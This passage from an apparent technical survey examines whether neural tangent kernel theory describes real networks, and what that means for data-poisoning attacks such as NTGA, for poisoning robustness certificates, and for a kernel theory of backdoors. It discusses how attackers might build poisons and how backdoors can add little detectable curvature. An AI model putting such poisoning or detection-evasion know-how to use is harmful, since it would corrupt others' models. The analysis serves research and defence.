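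These widths are sufficient for the guarantee, but narrower networks may be lazy too, because the proof adds up worst cases, such as every training error pushing a neuron in the same direction. With $\lambda_0=0.06$, its bound on how far a neuron can move is about $3{,}200/\sqrt p$. For a million neurons this is 3.2, which is larger than a typical starting weight, so the bound is uninformative even though the neurons may hardly move. The theorem doesn't give the width at which kernel predictions become accurate, let alone the width at which a kernel-made poison starts to work. Zhu also notes that the theorem's practical reach is narrow. For example, it excludes ReLU, which many of NTGA's victims used.

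In measurements, the change occurs at far smaller widths, at least for small datasets. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, trained fully connected networks of different widths on small samples of three image datasets. They recorded the trace of the empirical kernel (the sum of each image's similarity to itself) at initialisation and when the test loss was lowest. In a lazy network the trace hardly changes. Its relative change fell roughly as the width to the power −0.7 or −0.8, so the trace changed about a fifth or a sixth as much in a network ten times as wide. The number of independent patterns with substantial weight in the kernel rose with width and then levelled off.

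Nikolaou and colleagues use the two measures together to place the switch from feature learning to kernel-like behaviour at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The switch is gradual, and for the shallower network on CIFAR-10 the two measures give different widths. The trace is also an incomplete test, because a kernel's pattern of similarities can change while its overall size stays the same. Fort and colleagues designed their measure to detect that change.

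Yuan and Wu's fully connected victims had 512 neurons per hidden layer, close to these widths, but they trained on tens of thousands of images. Nikolaou and colleagues found, in a separate experiment with one small network, that more data made the trace grow faster as the training loss fell. They expect larger and harder datasets to change where the switch occurs. NTGA's fully connected victims may therefore have been well outside the lazy regime, and its deep convolutional victims differ even more from the networks Nikolaou and colleagues tested.

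### A test that changes the depth

Another way to test the correspondence is to change the architecture and see whether the network and its kernel respond alike. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. Adding the second layer reduced the network's prediction error by 7.35%, from 0.207 to 0.192. The errors of two versions of the NTK changed by about 0.1% or less, and a third version's error rose by 3.4%. The kernels' errors were also much lower than the networks', between 0.063 and 0.084. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernels doesn't hold well in practice.

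The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The data came from the kernel for a single hidden layer, one of the kernels under test, so regression with that kernel was the best possible predictor and a second layer couldn't improve on it. The two-layer network also trained for 6,000 passes, compared with 3,000 for the one-layer network, so longer training could explain some or all of its improvement. Kernel regression describes unlimited training, so networks that hadn't finished learning the patterns that take longest to learn would have higher errors even if the theory were exactly right.

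Liu and colleagues also point out that the kernel of an untrained network predicts about as well as the NTK, which they say should be impossible if the equivalence holds. But regression with that kernel does learn from the data, because it corresponds to training the last layer. The similarity, which the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 had also found, therefore doesn't contradict the theory. A stronger test would be to train both networks until they fit the training data, average over many initialisations, and compare their predictions with the kernel's point by point.

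### Infinite width without lazy training

Chizat and colleagues pointed out that dividing a one-hidden-layer network's sum by its width $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ can keep the network out of the lazy regime. Each neuron's gradient is then proportional to $1/m$, but a learning rate proportional to $m$ cancels this factor. Each neuron therefore moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so the kernel changes.

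Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered fully connected networks of any depth in which the multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the random starting weights and the learning rate all scale as powers of the width. Some combinations of these scalings make training unstable, and under others training doesn't change the network's function. They proved that every remaining combination has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The result holds when the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width.

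With the default scaling in deep-learning software, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to one over the width to keep training stable, and the infinite-width limit is then a fixed kernel. A finite network with default settings can still learn features. Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling that lets every layer change as much as stability allows. They tested its infinite-width limit on learning word meanings from text and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. This limit outperformed both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached the limit as they grew wider. The NTK's representations of words remained essentially random.

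St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that this division may be too simple. They point out that the word experiment used a network without a nonlinearity. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on similar text, and its last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9 from its starting values at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. The largest movement of a single neuron was 0.10 at the smaller width and 0.14 at the larger.

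A total movement that doesn't vanish is compatible with lazy training. If each of $m$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, the total distance stays roughly constant while the length of the activation vector grows as $\sqrt m$, so the relative change still goes to zero, and the kernel depends on averages over neurons. But the theory doesn't predict that both measurements grow between the two widths. These networks may have been too far from the limit, and two widths are too few to establish a trend. The experiment does show that a network with 30,000 neurons per layer can still change its internal representation measurably.

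### Whether the optimiser explains weak kernels

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, attributes the gap between fixed kernels and good finite networks at least partly to the optimiser, disputing the apparent explanation that fixed kernels lose because they can't learn features. The NTK formula describes training with plain gradient descent, while most modern networks train with methods such as Adam, which adds momentum and adjusts its step sizes.

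Sernau tested the idea on a small language model with six transformer layers, replacing some of its internal layers with alternatives. A standard kernel did worse than an ordinary layer whose features stayed frozen at their random starting values. Neither could learn features, so a lack of feature learning can't explain the difference. A new kernel, built to imitate a modified version of Adam, closely tracked the frozen layer across a range of widths. Both kernels were those of finite networks. Theory predicts that the new kernel would catch up with an ordinary layer that does learn features, but Sernau left testing this for future work.

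That theory starts from the observation that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature the network could learn, so the last layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. This shows that the network can represent the right function, but not that training will find it from a limited number of examples. Yuan and Wu's appeal to universal approximation leaves the second point unproven too.

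The CIFAR-10 results from 2020 also show that the optimiser cannot explain the whole gap between networks and their kernels. The baseline pooled network used plain gradient descent at a small learning rate and still beat its kernel by 3 points. Better image preprocessing reduced the gap to one or two points, so part of it came from neither features nor the optimiser. The optimiser is probably one of several causes, and probably a larger one for language models, where Adam is standard, than for these image classifiers.

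Sernau's formula for Adam still expresses the prediction as a sum of similarities, but it multiplies each training example's contribution by a factor that depends on the gradients at other steps of training. An attacker imitating Adam therefore has to work through the steps one by one instead of solving for time $t$ directly.

### Kernels that depend on the training data

The feature-learning limit can also lead to kernel regression, although with a different kind of kernel. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) studied infinitely wide networks that learn features and train with weight decay. When such a network reaches the end of training on squared loss, its prediction is

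$$f(x)=k_*(x,X)\,\big(K_*+cI\big)^{-1}Y,$$

where $c$ is proportional to the weight decay. This looks like ordinary ridge regression, but $k_*$ is the kernel at the end of training, and it depends on the training images and their labels.

This result requires weight decay, which makes the influence of the random starting weights fade, so the final function depends only on the final kernel. In an experiment with 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and a network 5,000 neurons wide, the formula matched the network's predictions well with weight decay and failed without it. Lauditi and colleagues derived a second adaptive kernel for networks that train with random noise, and it also came close to real networks.

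With enough data, the adaptive kernels had lower test losses than the fixed ones. In a small range of sample sizes, the fixed kernels did better because feature learning caused overfitting. The theory also matched convolutional networks about 1,000 channels wide. These results show that a finite network can be close to an infinite-width limit without being close to the NTK. However, the networks were shallow and trained on small datasets, so the results don't show that an adaptive kernel would describe a ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 images.

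A surrogate based on this limit would represent feature-learning victims better, but the attacker would lose the simple closed form. In NTGA, a changed pixel changes the kernel scores through a known formula, whereas in this limit it also changes what the network learns, and therefore the kernel itself. Lauditi and colleagues compute the weight-decay kernel by simulating all of training, in which each moment depends on all the earlier ones. An attacker using this kernel would therefore have to solve the inner half of the bilevel problem again, which the NTK had made unnecessary.

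Suppose the attacker could skip the simulation and write the final kernel table as the solution of an equation $K_*=F(K_*,X+\delta,Y)$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial K_*}{\partial\delta}=\Big(I-\frac{\partial F}{\partial K_*}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\delta}.$$

For a block of 4,000 images, $K_*$ has 16 million entries, so the matrix to invert has 16 million rows and columns, or about $2.6\times10^{14}$ entries. This matrix is over a thousand times the size of the second-derivative matrix for Muñoz-González and colleagues' small digit network. Iterative methods could avoid storing the matrix, and an attacker could hold the kernel fixed for a few steps before recomputing it. But differentiating through the training of a finite network, as Engstrom and colleagues did, may well be easier.

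The attacker may not need any of this if the poison is a pattern that networks learn quickly. The toy network $f(x)=\sum_j u_jv_jx_j$ shows why, where $x_1$ is the strength of an image's real content and $x_2$ is the strength of the poison's pattern. Its kernel is $\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)\,x_jx_j'$, so as a feature's weights grow during training, the kernel also grows in that feature's direction. Suppose that $u_j=v_j$ at the start and that, early in training, the loss gradient has magnitude 2 with respect to the poison's coefficient $u_2v_2$ and magnitude 1 with respect to the content's coefficient $u_1v_1$.

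If the kernel stays fixed, the coefficients grow to 5 and 3 times their starting values by $\eta t=1$. If the kernel changes with the weights, they grow exponentially, by factors of $e^4\approx55$ and $e^2\approx7.4$. Feature learning therefore increases the poison's lead from a factor of 1.7 to 7.4. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik's finding that a weaker trigger can suffice when the victim learns features. If the network learned the poison's pattern more slowly than the real content, the same effect would favor the content.

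## Proofs about poisoned networks that take the kernel as exact

Attackers use the kernel formula to find harmful poisons, but defenders can also use it to prove that no poison within a given limit changes a prediction. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, depends more on the accuracy of the kernel approximation than an attack does. If the kernel describes a network badly, a poison made with it may still do harm, but a certificate may be false.

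### Soft-margin training as a support vector machine

NTGA's formula assumes squared loss. Most of the certificates instead assume the soft-margin loss, which for labels $y_i=\pm1$ is

$$\tfrac12\|a\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the last layer's weights and $C$ sets how much errors count against the penalty on those weights. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, rely on a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues. It states that an infinitely wide network trained on this loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the network's NTK as its kernel. The SVM predicts

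$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

Training an SVM is a convex problem, so optimality conditions identify its solution. Under these conditions, a training example's weight $\alpha_i$ is zero if $y_if(x_i)>1$ and $C$ if $y_if(x_i)<1$. Only examples with $y_if(x_i)=1$ can have a weight in between. In the earlier example with two training images, a large $C$ gives both images a weight of 2.5 and the validation image a score of 0.75, as kernel regression did.

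The defender imposes these conditions as constraints in place of the training run, treats both the poison and the weights $\alpha_i$ as unknowns, and searches for the lowest score an attacker could give the test example's current class. Two yes-or-no variables per training example record which condition applies. If the other constraints are linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. If the lowest score is above zero, no permitted poison changes the prediction.

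### Certificates against changed features

Gosch and colleagues applied this to graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper. The attacker can change the features of some nodes by a limited amount, but not their labels. In the backdoor version, the attacker can also change the test node.

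The limit on each feature gives a range for the inner product of any two nodes' features, and so for each kernel score. The program still contains products of two unknowns, a weight $\alpha_j$ and a kernel score $k(x_i,x_j)$. Gosch and colleagues replace each product with a new variable that can lie anywhere between $\alpha_j$ times the lowest score and $\alpha_j$ times the highest. This makes the program linear but gives the imagined attacker too much freedom. The similarity of node 1 to node 2 can even differ from that of node 2 to node 1.

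The method can fail to certify a robust prediction, as the two-image example shows. Suppose the attacker can change each similarity between different images by up to 0.12. The validation image's similarity is then at least 0.68 to one training image and at most 0.62 to the other, so the real SVM always classifies it correctly. But if the program sets the similarity between the training images to 0.48 in one condition and 0.72 in the other, the score falls to about −0.09 and the certificate fails. For the SVM, however, the method never certifies a vulnerable prediction.

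The experiments covered seven graph neural network designs and a fully connected network, mostly with one hidden layer. The two main graphs had 1,235 and 4,660 nodes, with 20 labelled nodes each. Even when the attacker could perturb all 20, the method certified some predictions, whereas a certificate that allows arbitrary changes to those nodes would certify none. Gosch and colleagues also attacked the SVMs by gradient ascent. The attacks came close to the certified limits for small perturbations, but not for larger ones.

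### Certificates against flipped labels

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, consider an attacker who changes labels and leaves the features alone. The kernel scores are then known numbers, and the products that remain involve labels, which can only be +1 or −1. Linear constraints can express such products exactly. For $z_i=\alpha_i\tilde y_i$, where $\tilde y_i$ is the possibly flipped label, they amount to

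$$|z_i-\alpha_i|\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad |z_i+\alpha_i|\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

Setting $\tilde y_i=1$ leaves only $z_i=\alpha_i$, and setting $\tilde y_i=-1$ leaves only $z_i=-\alpha_i$. The certificate is therefore exact for the SVM, so a prediction that fails it is vulnerable.

Certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that were both correctly classified and certified, varied widely with the architecture. On a citation graph with 1,245 nodes and 20 labels, where a 5% budget lets the attacker flip one label, it was 79.1% for APPNP (which spreads predictions along the graph's links), 52.8% for GraphSAGE (another graph network), and 22.7% for a fully connected network. The ranking changed between datasets. On a six-class graph with 2,110 nodes and 120 labels, a standard graph convolutional network was 66% accurate on clean data, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% against one flip and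 zero against two.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different flips for each test node, but a real attacker has to poison the training set once. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also computed the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips can change. With four of the 20 labels flipped on the citation graph, the node-by-node method could not certify any prediction, but any single set of flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged. For the convolutional network, the share was 43.6% with either four or five flips. It is unclear why the fifth flip did not lower it. One possibility is that a few flips can push almost every node into one class, which leaves the nodes already in that class unchanged.

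### Reaching CIFAR-10

The exact program is practical for at most a few hundred labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, avoid it by making $C$ very small. If

$$C\sum_j|k(x_i,x_j)|\le1$$

for every training example, no example's score can exceed 1, so every weight equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of $\sum_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)$. This is also the kernel's prediction at the very start of training, when NTGA's attack time is close to zero.

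The worst attack is now easy to find. Suppose four training examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 to the correct class's score, for a total of 1.1. Flipping the first example's label lowers the score to 0.1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.7. No other single flip lowers the score as much as the first, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two.

On CIFAR-10, this certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. The certified network takes features from a separate network, trained without labels using SimCLR, and passes them through one infinitely wide hidden layer with no nonlinearity. Its kernel is proportional to the inner product of the features, so the certificate in effect covers only a linear classifier on fixed features.

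Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certify ensembles in which each network trains on a separate part of the data and the majority vote decides. Earlier certificates assumed that one flipped label could change any network's vote. The new method computes how many flips it would take to change each vote, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the majority. With kernel ridge regression on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 flips for ten parts and 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it was 356 flips for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200.

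### What the certificates cover

All the kernel certificates in these papers are for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, the papers cite a bound on the difference between the network and the SVM. The bound holds with high probability and shrinks as $\ln w/\sqrt w$. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it directly because its constants are unknown. Certifying a finite network would require the worst-case score to exceed the bound, and the bound to hold for every poisoned dataset the attacker could choose. Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certificate incomplete for a network that is too narrow, meaning it misses some robust predictions. But without a known bound, it could also certify vulnerable ones.

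None of the papers appears to check a kernel certificate by training finite networks on poisoned data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify finite networks, but with another group's method, which bounds the weights during training and does not use the kernel. A simple check would take little compute, because with 20 labels there are only 20 ways to flip one. A researcher could train a graph network on each version at several widths and count how many certified predictions change.

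The loss itself raises another doubt, which applies even at infinite width. In the earlier formula for a network with one hidden layer, the part of the NTK that comes from training the hidden layer is proportional to the squared last-layer weights $a_j^2$. The soft-margin loss penalises those weights, so their random starting values decay during training and that part of the kernel fades. At the end of training, setting the gradient with respect to $a_j$ to zero gives

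$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x_i).$$

This is an SVM with the last-layer kernel, not the NTK. So if the hidden weights barely move, a very wide network should end up with a different kernel from the one in the certificate. The same program could use the last-layer kernel instead. This would not change the CIFAR-10 result for a single small-$C$ network, because without a nonlinearity the two parts of the kernel are proportional.

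A defender is still in a better position than NTGA's attacker, who has to guess the victim's architecture, because the defender can choose the architecture, width and loss. However, theory guarantees lazy training only at enormous widths. The defender could also deploy the SVM itself, since the certificates hold exactly for it and it trains quickly on 20 labels. Neither option protects someone who wants to train an ordinary network that learns features.

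### A kernel theory of backdoors

Granziol calls kernel ridge regression an exact model of wide networks. In his formula for $m$ nearly identical poisons, which also appeared in the discussion of NTBA, the change $\Delta f$ in a triggered test image's score first grows in proportion to $m$, then levels off at $k_0y_t/k_\zeta$. Here $k_0$ is the test image's similarity to the poisons, $k_\zeta$ is a poison's similarity to itself, and $y_t$ is the attacker's label.

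The new prediction concerns input curvature, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A backdoor makes the model sensitive to the trigger, so a defender might find the trigger in the direction of greatest curvature, the top eigenvector. Granziol derives the curvature that the poisons add in this direction as

$$\Lambda=\frac{\|\nabla_xk_0\|^2}{k_0^2}\,(\Delta f)^2 .$$

He calls $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$ the exponential kernel, where $r$ is the distance between the test image and the poisons and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For this kernel, the first factor is $r^2/\ell^4$. Moving the test image from $r=\ell$ to $r=0.1\ell$ makes the poison's effect 1.6 times as large but cuts the curvature by a factor of 37. Test images nearly identical to the poisons can therefore trigger a strong backdoor that adds little curvature. The derivation drops a second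 curvature term, which is zero only if the model fits the label used in the loss.

This result depends on the kernel being flat at zero distance. The Laplace kernel $e^{-r/\sigma}$ has a sharp peak there, and the first factor is $1/\sigma^2$ at every distance, so near-clones have no such advantage. The NTK of a ReLU network also has a sharp peak where two inputs coincide. Granziol's theory requires a smooth kernel, so it does not cover the infinite-width kernels of the networks he tested.

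He trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with a small L-shaped trigger. Attack success rose with the share of poisoned images, and on both datasets the attack began to work before the trigger became visible in the top eigenvector. This agrees with the predicted lag but only weakly supports the exponential kernel, because the square alone would produce some lag, with half the effect giving a quarter of the curvature. The experiments compared the eigenvector's direction with the trigger but did not test whether curvature grows as the square of the effect. They also do not test the levelling-off of the score, because attack success cannot exceed 100% whatever the kernel.

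Checking only the top eigenvector can understate the trace a backdoor leaves. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 1% of the images poisoned, the trigger had an overlap of 0.94 out of 1 with the second eigenvector. Warping the image, which is harder to see than the L shape, left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned.

The theory also predicts that penalising the loss's gradient with respect to the input weakens backdoors but reduces accuracy somewhat. The experiments showed both effects, but the protection could be temporary. With 2% of the data poisoned and a strong penalty, the attack's success rate rose from 6.6% after 90 passes through the training data to 70.7% after 450. Granziol's conclusion that the defence produces networks immune to poisoning is therefore too strong.

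The tight-cluster assumption has only partial support. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the trigger cut the distance from each non-target class's average features to the target class to 20–30% of its original value. The triggered images still had 40–90% of the spread of clean ones. Granziol did not work out how much this departure from identical poisons affects his formulas, or measure $\ell$ for the network. The network had also learned the features in which the clustering appeared, partly from the poisons themselves. A fixed kernel cannot pull images together during training, so this evidence relies on feature learning that the kernel model leaves out.
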